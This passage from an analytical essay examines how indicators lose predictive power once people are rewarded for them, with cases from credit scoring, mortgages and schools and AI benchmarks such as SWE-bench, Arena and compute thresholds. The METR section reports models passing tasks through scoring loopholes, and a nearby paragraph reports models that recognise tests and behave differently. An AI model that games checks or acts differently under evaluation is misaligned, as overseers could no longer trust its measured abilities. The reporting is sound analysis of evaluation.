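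Even with a good record, a reviewer won't be able to tell whether some warnings were correct. Suppose a company's tests gave ten warnings. Harm followed four. After three others, the company did nothing and no harm followed. After the last three, it withheld the model and no harm followed. Counting those last three as false alarms gives the tests a success rate of 40%, and counting them as correct gives 70%. Leaving them out gives four out of seven, or 57%, but that assumes the warnings the company acted on were typical. If it acted mainly on the most serious ones, as it probably should, 57% is likely too low. A reviewer should therefore report the range from 40% to 70%.

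## When people are rewarded for the reading

In Woodford's models, the indicator stays accurate but stops predicting because a central bank acts on it. A reading can also become inaccurate if someone gains from raising it. A borrower with a better credit score pays less interest, and a private school with better exam results attracts more students. Both have a reason to manage the indicator, and perhaps to game it.

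*Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge borrowers. The score depends partly on how much of their available card credit borrowers use. A borrower can raise the score by spreading the same spending over more cards, without becoming any less likely to default.

### Quality plus gaming

A simple model covers much of what can go wrong:

reading = q + g

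Here q is true quality and g is the number of points gaming adds. If gaming raises every borrower's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same, so a lender who takes the best half of the applicants picks the same people as before. But a lender with a fixed pass mark will approve some people who would otherwise have failed. Equal gaming can push an index over a fixed threshold in the same way.

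Usually some people game more than others. If gaming varies independently of quality, each extra point in the reading raises the best straight-line estimate of quality by

slope = var(q) / (var(q) + var(g))

where var is the variance. The table sets the variance of quality at 1.

| Variance of gaming | Slope | Correlation of reading with quality | Estimated quality of someone whose reading is 2 points above average |
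|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 points above average |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 point above average |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 points above average |

A lender who learned the slope before the gaming began would still estimate that person's quality at 2 points above average, which is four times the correct estimate in the last row. In this model, the slope also equals the share of the variation in quality that the reading explains.

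Forecasters usually follow a series over time, so changes in the amount of gaming matter as well. Suppose quality rises by 3 points a year. Then people discover a trick that adds another 2 points a year to the reading for three years, until everyone is using it. Growth in the reading jumps from 3 points a year to 5, then drops back to 3. A forecaster watching for changes in the growth rate would see an acceleration and then a slowdown, although quality rose at the same rate throughout. Comparing changes instead of levels, the usual remedy for a shared trend, doesn't help because the false signal is in the changes.

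### Why higher stakes can make a reading less informative

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, explain why the variance of gaming grows with the reward. In their model, people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can do more than that. As the reward grows, the reading reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

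A second paper by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), has a version simple enough to calculate:

x = η + mβγ

The reading is x, the natural action is η, and gaming ability is γ. The decision-maker gives the reading a weight of β, and m is how easy the reading is to manipulate in general. Doubling β doubles everyone's gaming, which quadruples the variance of the gaming.

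Suppose η and γ are independent, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. The slope is then 1/(1 + β²). A lender who has never used the score finds a slope of 1 in past data and gives the score a weight of 1. Borrowers respond by gaming the score, and the slope falls to 0.5. When the lender cuts the weight to 0.5, borrowers gain less from gaming the score, and the slope recovers to 0.8. The lender raises the weight to 0.8, and the slope falls to 0.61. The swings get smaller until the weight and the slope both settle at about 0.68. The lender is now using the right weight for the way borrowers behave, but the score explains only 68% of the variation in quality, compared with all of it when nobody used the score.

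Someone who tests an indicator on data from before people were rewarded for its reading can therefore overestimate how well it will predict once they are. *Muddled Information* also finds that showing people's actions to more observers can make the information worse for those who already had it. For example, if landlords and employers start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game them, and the scores may become less informative to lenders.

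A reading can still reveal quality when people game it. Frankel and Kartik point to a standard result from the economics of signalling. If raising the reading is always easier for people of higher quality, the ranking can be perfect even when everyone games. For example, if each person's gaming adds an amount equal to their quality, the reading is twice their quality, and anyone who knows this can halve it. Information is lost when some people are good at gaming for reasons unrelated to their quality.

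### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several failures with different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, which Thomas and Uminsky (2020) summarise in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. The examples in this table are new.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure differs from the goal, so a very high reading partly reflects the difference | The salesperson with the best month was probably lucky as well as good |
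| Extremal | The relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values | A slightly longer working week suggests strong orders, but an 80-hour week may mean that half the staff have left |
| Causal | The measure goes with the goal but doesn't cause it | Umbrella sales go up when it rains, but a farmer who buys umbrellas gets no extra rain |
| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | A borrower spreads spending over more cards |

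Only the adversarial variant requires someone to game the measure. The regressional variant can affect anyone who picks the highest readings, even if everyone is honest. The harm it does depends on how large the occasional error can be.

### How extreme the errors can get

Suppose the true quality of 1,000 applicants is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measure is exact for 990 of them, but a mistake or a trick adds 1 to the scores of the other ten, who are picked at random. The measure still has a correlation of about 0.95 with quality, which most users would consider excellent.

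| Applicants chosen by the measure | Their average quality |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 100 | 0.91 |
| Top 20 | 0.75 |
| Top 10 | 0.50 |

Selecting the top 10% of applicants works very well, but selecting the top 1% is no better than selecting at random, because all ten places go to the applicants with the false point.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when a measure equals the goal plus an independent error, the effect of selecting for high readings depends on how the goal and the error are distributed. If both follow a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that selecting higher readings keeps improving the goal, though the correlation between measure and goal slowly weakens among the top readings. If the error follows a power law, in which huge values are much more common, and the goal has a maximum,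 stricter selection first improves the goal and then worsens it, eventually to the level expected with no selection.

For errors with thick tails, they suggest choosing at least about a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. That is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Choosing only the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious. For the applicants above, it gives about the top third, but the top tenth were better. When the goal can also take extreme values, selection must be much stricter before it does damage. In one of their examples, where both the error and the goal follow power laws, the damage appears only when about one candidate in four million is chosen. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, the measure works extremely well at the top.

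*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its cases, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and choosing ever higher readings drives the goal towards its minimum, which is worse than picking at random. This could happen with a rewarded indicator if the weakest candidates have the most to gain from gaming it.

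These results matter for any series that tracks a record, because it keeps only the highest reading so far, the strictest selection possible.

### Mortgage models after lenders began selling their loans

American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records, provide unusually detailed evidence of how a reward can affect a forecast. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied such loans from 1997 to 2006. The figures here are from the paper's 2009 draft.

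During those years lenders increasingly securitised their loans, bundling them and selling them to investors. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% to almost 85%. A lender who keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it can be worth paying someone to check whether the borrower's job is secure or the house is overvalued. Investors can't verify these judgements, so they price loans on what they can see, mainly the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender who plans to sell therefore gains nothing from the extra checks and has a reason to drop them.

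Rewarding people for the reading can ruin a forecast even if no one fakes a credit score. Borrowers with a score of 600 who got loans in 1998 had often passed other checks too, but by 2005 borrowers with the same score were more likely to have got loans without those checks.

Rajan and colleagues first looked at interest rates. In 1997, credit scores and relative loan size explained about 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were using less of the other information.

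They then fitted a model of defaults to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the errors grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model had predicted about 6%. The table gives the actual default rate minus the predicted one, in percentage points, for the last two years.

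| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted with data up to the previous year | Refitted model that also uses later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and large loans and, from 2003 on, for those who had given little proof of income or assets. A lender would learn most from extra checks in these cases. As a control, the three economists predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before the big rise in securitisation, and the average error was close to zero.

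Falling house prices also explain a good part of the failure. Allowing for them removes about 40% of the refitted model's error for 2005 and 60% for 2006. This test favours the house-price explanation, because it gives the model actual prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. But the national index didn't show a two-year fall until August 2007, so falling prices can't explain the errors on loans made from 2001 to 2004.

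Securitisation also lowered lenders' funding costs, which may have made it worthwhile to lend to riskier borrowers. In that case, interest rates should have varied more among people with the same score, but they varied less. Borrowers might also have gamed their scores. A gamed score should fall soon after the loan, but in a second dataset such falls were more common among people with high scores, while the model's errors were largest among people with low scores.

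The most serious challenge came later, in Kiefer and Mayock's *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020), which used loans made between 2004 and 2016 from across the mortgage market, including loans that lenders had kept. Both traditional and machine-learning models quickly lost accuracy when applied to loans from other years. This also happened with loans made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock argue that the link between a borrower's characteristics and later events that trigger default, such as a fall in house prices, keeps changing.

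Default models can therefore break down without a boom in private securitisation, but this doesn't rule out lenders' incentives as a cause. Loans with full and with little documentation were mostly in the same areas, so local house prices and unemployment can't easily explain why the models' errors differed between the two groups. Lenders could also still sell loans to government-backed buyers such as Fannie Mae after 2008, so they may still have had a reason to skip the extra checks. Incentives probably made the models less accurate before 2007, but they account for far less than the full 25.5-point error for 2006.

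### Comparing a rewarded reading with an unrewarded one

Gaming is easier to detect with a second measurement that nobody has a reason to manipulate. In the 2000s, English hospitals were under pressure to see emergency patients within four hours. According to official figures, they did so for 90% of patients, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly (Bevan and Hood 2006, cited by Thomas and Uminsky). Some patients may have misremembered, but hospitals had also made people wait in queues of ambulances, and had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

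The same study describes how managers can deliberately keep a reading low. Under Soviet production targets, a sensible factory director might beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a much better result would raise the next year's target. When managers are rewarded for a reading, it can therefore understate improvement as well as overstate it.

Schools often have two such measurements, a high-stakes test and a low-stakes one. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, review American studies in which scores rose on tests used to judge schools, but not always on low-stakes tests. Some teachers had concentrated on a narrow set of skills, some schools had changed which pupils took the test, and a few people had cheated.

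Their own study, of a Brazilian exam called the ENEM, found the opposite. Many students already took the ENEM in their last year of school because the government used it to measure school quality, but the result made little difference to them. In 2009, Brazil's federal universities began replacing their own admissions exams with the ENEM, though some switched years later than others. So similar students took the same exam with high stakes in some states and low stakes in others. The three economists compared the change in results in states where the universities switched with the change elsewhere.

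The switch widened the score gap between private and public school students by roughly 10%, with especially large gains at private schools that taught for the exam, as critics of such exams would expect. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed at university and graduated. The correlations rose by 10–30%, depending on the outcome. They also rose among students on the same courses, so the reason wasn't just that higher scores got people into better universities. The earnings data came too early in the students' careers to settle whether the scores also became better predictors of earnings.

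The simple model can produce this result if the low-stakes reading contains noise. Suppose the reading is q + n, where quality q and noise n each have variance 1. Its correlation with quality is 0.71. If higher stakes lead students to prepare, and preparation adds half of q to each score, the reading becomes 1.5q + n and the correlation rises to 0.83. Preparation makes the reading more predictive here because the students who gain most from it will also do well later. In Brazil, private school students improved across a wide range of skills, and the skills that improved most tended to be better predictors of success at university.

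An indicator can also keep some of its predictive power after people have watched it for decades. Share prices and home-building figures, both on the 1938 list, still gave warning of the 1990 downturn, although building permits later contributed to the false recession signal of 2024. They probably lasted partly because a builder who applies for a permit gains nothing from raising the national total, and moving the whole stock market would be very expensive.

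### When a rewarded indicator stays informative

The most useful thing to find out is the easiest way to improve the reading. Brazilian students could get higher scores by learning things that also helped them at university, but an English hospital could improve its official waiting times by leaving patients in ambulances. It also matters whether people neglect what the reading leaves out. Mortgage lenders, for example, could drop checks that investors couldn't see and still get the same price for a loan.

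| Question | The reading tends to stay informative if | It tends to lose predictive power if |
|---|---|---|
| What is the cheapest way to raise it? | Improving the real thing | Changing only the reading |
| Who can raise it most easily? | People of higher quality, or everyone equally | People whose quality is no higher than average |
| What happens to qualities it leaves out? | People still have a reason to maintain them | People save money or effort by neglecting them |
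| Does the amount of gaming change? | It stays about the same | It starts, spreads or stops while forecasters are using the series |
| How large can one false reading be? | Small, or users average many readings | Very large, and users look only at the top |
| Who gains from a higher reading? | Nobody who can move it much | Someone who can move it cheaply |

The way people try to raise an indicator's reading can change as the stakes rise. A student preparing for a mathematics exam may spend most of the first hundred hours learning mathematics and most of the next hundred guessing what the examiners will ask. An indicator's good record at modest stakes is therefore weak evidence that it will stay informative when much more depends on it.

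## AI measures that became targets

A high score on a well-known test can bring an AI developer customers, investors and press coverage, so developers have a reason to improve their results on many of the measures an index builder might use. For each measure, the builder needs to know what people thought it predicted, who gained from a better result, what changed afterwards, and what else could explain the change. The last of these is usually the hardest to establish, because a measure can also become misleading when models have answered all the solvable questions on a test, when some questions are faulty, or when the test is applied to a new technology.

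### Practice for the test

People use public benchmarks to predict how well a model will handle similar work elsewhere. A benchmark can mislead them if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called **contamination**. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on web text, and benchmark questions often end up online.

Contamination is hard to rule out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews the ways it happens. A filter that looks for exact copies misses paraphrased questions. Questions can also reach a model indirectly, through training data derived from the benchmark. A developer who keeps testing new versions against the same hidden questions learns something from each score, even if nobody sees the questions.

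Some developers carefully check their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. But a developer can pass such a check and still train a model on thousands of new questions of the same type as those in the benchmark.

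Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this kind of practice, which they don't regard as cheating. They tested 56 language models on two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. One was MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the other was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. They then fitted this model to the scores:

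score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is pre-training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

A forecaster could easily take that lead for a gain in algorithmic efficiency. To check, the three researchers gave every model the same extra training and then tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, leaving a small difference that was not statistically significant.

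The researchers also reproduced the lead by giving extra training to only some of the older models. Those models then beat the other older models by slightly more than the newer models had.

The format of the questions also affected the results. ARC and HellaSwag are normally scored by taking the ending a model rates as most likely as its answer, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no lead on these benchmarks until the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, which produced a large lead. Removing the list from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead there. These models had mainly become better at multiple-choice tests. Memorised answers can't easily explain the changes, because the questions stayed the same.

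Comparing models by their original scores would have led to large errors. After equal practice, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. The measured improvement since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Developers usually adapt such models before releasing them, so the original scores may also be poor predictors of how the finished products perform.

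The newer models' skill was still useful, because someone who wanted a mathematics problem solved could use a newer model straight away, while an older one needed extra training first. The practice may also have helped with mathematics outside the benchmark, much as preparing for the ENEM helped Brazilian students at university. The experiment didn't test for that, and the models it covered came before reasoning models.

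Practice can make scores easier to forecast. The older models scored no better than guessing on MMLU below about 10^22 FLOP of training compute. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and a simple trend in compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. A forecaster who extrapolates from small models could therefore start with models trained with about one-seventeenth of the compute, provided all the models get the same practice.

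### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model gets a problem's description and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version. Scores on it soon became standard in model announcements, and people used them to track how close AI was to doing software engineering on its own.

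Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this to faults in the benchmark, though a forecaster might have concluded that AI was improving more slowly at programming. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

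In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A correct fix that uses another name will fail. In another problem, the description covers one repair, but the tests check for three.

About 82 of the problems are faulty, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that limit at 80.9%, and their scores would have levelled off even if their programming had kept improving.

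OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them while questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check for that in the strongest cases.

Ordinary test runs also showed signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, information from the project's release notes.

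Scores later rose well above 84%. On Hacker News, a commenter who identified himself as a co-creator of SWE-bench put the best score at 93.9% and called the benchmark saturated. A model with that score failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized details during training or inferred from the surrounding code what the tests were likely to require, but the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

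Faulty tests can make AI progress appear to slow, and contamination that spreads from one generation of models to the next can make it appear to accelerate.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 200 tasks were found to be broken in an AI-assisted review, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

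Some of the broken tasks reject correct work, and others test so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers found such weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. Because these errors can raise or lower the score, nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are still sound, which limits how misleading the score can be.

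| | At the start | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 170 | 587 |
| Fewest sound tasks this could include | 0 | 368 |
| Most sound tasks this could include | 170 | 512 |

Even in the worst case, the number of sound tasks passed rose from 170 to 368, so faulty tasks can't explain the whole increase. Contamination could explain some of the rest, though OpenAI found it much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

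OpenAI's findings call for some caution because it competes with the other developers whose models it examined, although its examples also include its own model. A bigger limitation is that neither audit compared scores with useful work. The audits show that the scores were wrong, but not that they had become worse at predicting what a model could do for a software company. Showing that would require measuring how well the scores predicted such work before and after developers started competing on the benchmark.

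### The Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with a formula that also works for sports:

P(model A beats model B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. The site publishes them on a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. Many people took the ranking as a guide to which model users would prefer, and a developer that reached the top got a lot of publicity.

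*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about 2 million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on the site shortly before launching Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. A developer could test many versions privately and publish only the best score.

The best of several scores tends to be too high because it is partly luck. If N versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s, then on average

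best score ≈ true score + k · s

where k is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues' own entries had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which implies that s was about 10. Luck alone would then add about 6 points for two versions and 20 points for 27.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of multiple entries on the real Chatbot Arena site. The researchers, many of whom work at the AI company Cohere, entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

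Arena responded that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the higher-scoring copy still gets a score biased upward by luck. Arena's stronger argument is that this bias shrinks as people keep voting after a model's release, because the new votes don't depend on its earlier luck. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage falls towards zero as more votes come in.

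Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which private testing added far more. Arena objected that the size of the effect depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The paper also gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which is hard to reconcile. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on the size of the bias.

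If the versions really differ, testing also helps a developer find the one that voters like best, and that advantage doesn't fade. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find good models. But the testing helps users only if the developer releases the version that won.

In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its new model Llama 4 Maverick, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had entered a special version, tuned for conversation, that the public could not download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It dropped to fifth place when Arena adjusted for style, and the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

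Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models at the time, and Meta's entry had the word "Experimental" in its name. Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

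The fall from second place to 32nd exaggerates the difference, because many models had nearly the same score. Still, Meta's figure was a very poor predictor of how people would rate the downloadable model, although it was accurate for the model tested. Arena's current rules, described in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer who wants an early place on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several versions privately.

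They also receive many of the requests people type and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. To see how much this data could help, they trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with another AI model as the judge.

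| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that ArenaHard uses fixed requests and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings are 98.6% correlated with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained on requests of this kind.

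The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because MMLU tests knowledge and few people would expect practice with chat requests to add much knowledge. The trained models may really have become better at answering the kinds of requests people type into the site. The experiment shows that Arena data can raise one score a lot without raising another, but not whether Arena has become worse at predicting what users like.

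Scores on the site can change for other reasons too. The share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, which would favour models good at Russian. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters. Those models' scores reflect an older mix of requests, so they are not fully comparable with the scores of newer models.

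### Time horizons when a model cheats

METR's time horizon is meant to indicate how long a task AI can complete without help. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, and a model can sometimes pass one by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Training may encourage this, because passing an automatic check through a loophole earns the same reward as doing the task properly.

In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours, if runs with cheating counted as failures, to over 270 hours, if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

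An invented example shows how the choice of how to score cheating can make so much difference. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks under either scoring method, and the longest tasks take 16 hours. The table gives the horizon from a curve like METR's, drawn through the success rates at one hour and 16 hours.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 45% | 11 hours |
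| 55% | 26 hours |
| 67% | 290 hours |

If the model fails more than half of the longest tasks, the horizon lies within the range METR has tested. If it passes more than half, the curve has to be extended beyond the longest task until it falls to 50%. The curve also becomes flatter, so a few more successes push that point much further out. In this example, a difference of 22 percentage points on one group of tasks makes the horizon more than 20 times longer. The huge range for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come partly from a shortage of long tasks, with cheating determining whether the estimate falls within the tested range or beyond it.

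Counting every run in which a model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. A forecaster can use either rule, but has to apply the same one to every model. With a doubling time of four months, switching from the strict rule to the lenient one would look like about a year and a half of progress.

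A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case its results may not carry over to real use, as the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Recognising tests is less of a problem if the same tasks would also make the model suspect a test in real use, because it would then probably behave similarly in both.

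### Legal thresholds of training compute

Lawmakers use training compute to predict which models might be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10^26. Compute suits a legal rule because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Here developers benefit from a lower figure, because models below the threshold carry fewer legal duties.

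There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below one of these thresholds, but the evidence strongly suggests that technical change has weakened the link between compute and capability.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a good example. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also use, training compute is about six operations per parameter per token:

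6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. DeepSeek's model beat Meta's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, so a regulator who looked only at compute would have picked out the weaker model.

DeepSeek had other reasons to save compute. American export rules restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, and training with less compute saves money. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for training GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

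A fixed compute threshold becomes less meaningful every year as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs only an eighth as much after two years. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP two years after a law was written would then perform like one that needed almost 8 × 10^25 when it was written. The factor of eight would be 28 if compute needs halved every five months, and about three if they halved every fourteen, the two ends of the published range.

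If developers deliberately kept models below 10^25 FLOP, there would probably be an unusual number of models just below that threshold and few just above it. Economists who study taxes look for a similar pattern, an unusual number of people with incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. But outsiders could easily miss this pattern in AI because there are few large models and outside estimates of their compute are often rough.

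### Coding activity and finished software

To find out whether AI is making its programmers more productive, an employer can count the changes they make to the company's code. The count is easy to get and is available well before a product is finished, so it is an attractive leading indicator of deployment. But if the company orders its programmers to use AI and judges them by their activity, they can easily raise the count by splitting one change into five, or by accepting AI-written code that colleagues later have to repair.

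Even when nobody games a measure of coding activity, more activity may not bring much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Suppose a group of programmers used to produce one release for every 100 code changes. If the group now makes 280 changes, an increase of 180%, a forecaster using the old ratio would predict 2.8 releases. If releases rise by only 30%, to 1.3, the forecast is more than twice the actual number. The error would be smaller for programmers whose code changes rose by less.

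These results could have arisen without anyone padding the count. Human review may be the bottleneck, as at Anthropic. Programmers may also use AI for experiments they never intend to release. Weak demand could explain the downloads, since a new version of an app doesn't necessarily bring new users. Whatever the reason, an indicator based on the old relationship between activity and releases would now overestimate output.

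### Requests for grid connections in Texas

A company that wants to build a data centre has to request a power connection long before it can switch on any machines, so these requests could give early notice of new computing capacity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, tracks requests from large power users. By late 2025 they had grown to more than 200 gigawatts, most of them for data centres. The highest demand ERCOT had ever recorded was about 85 gigawatts.

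A place in the queue for a power connection is valuable, so a company planning one data centre may apply at several sites and build at whichever gets power first. A landowner may apply without a customer, because land with a connection sells for more. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law meant to discourage this, requires large new users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

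Duplicate requests are a serious problem for a forecaster only if their share changes. Suppose 100 planned data centres of equal size each lead to two requests. A forecaster who knows this can halve the total. If the number of planned centres then rises to 110 and each leads to four requests, the queue grows by 120% but planned capacity by only 10%. The new law could have the opposite effect by leading companies to withdraw duplicates, which would shrink the queue while construction continued as before.

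Much of the growth in requests is probably real, because companies are building data centres quickly. Many queued projects are not due to open for years, so it is too early to say what share will go ahead, or whether that share is falling.

### Which measures have become worse at predicting

Showing that a measure has lost predictive power takes more evidence than showing that its readings are inflated. It requires comparing what the measure led people to expect with what happened, and only some of these cases include that comparison. The table lists those cases first.

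| Measure | Effect on prediction | Main evidence | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU and GSM8K scores, as a guide to results after equal practice | Loss demonstrated | Newer models' lead vanished and rankings changed | The practice may have added real skill |
| Llama 4's Arena score, as a guide to the downloadable model | Failure demonstrated in one case | The tuned version ranked second and the downloadable one 32nd | Many models had nearly equal scores |
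| Training compute, as a guide to capability | Loss demonstrated | DeepSeek-V3 beat a model that took over ten times the compute | Technical change, with no evidence of deliberate avoidance |
| Coding activity, as a guide to finished software | Loss demonstrated | Activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30% | Review and testing take time, and some code is experimental |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading distorted, effect on prediction not measured | Models recalled fixes, and about 82 of 500 problems were faulty | Faulty problems can look like a slowdown |
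| SWE-bench Pro | Reading distorted, effect on prediction not measured | About 30% of tasks were broken | Much of the rise in scores was on sound tasks |
| Best Arena score from several private versions | Reading inflated at first, effect on prediction not measured | Identical copies scored 17 points apart | Luck fades with fresh votes, and some versions really are better |
| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading uncertain, effect on prediction not measured | Estimates ran from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Too few long tasks |
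| Requests for grid connections in Texas | Reading probably inflated, effect on prediction not measured | Requests exceeded twice the record demand | Real growth in data-centre construction |

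## Keeping an index predictive after it is published

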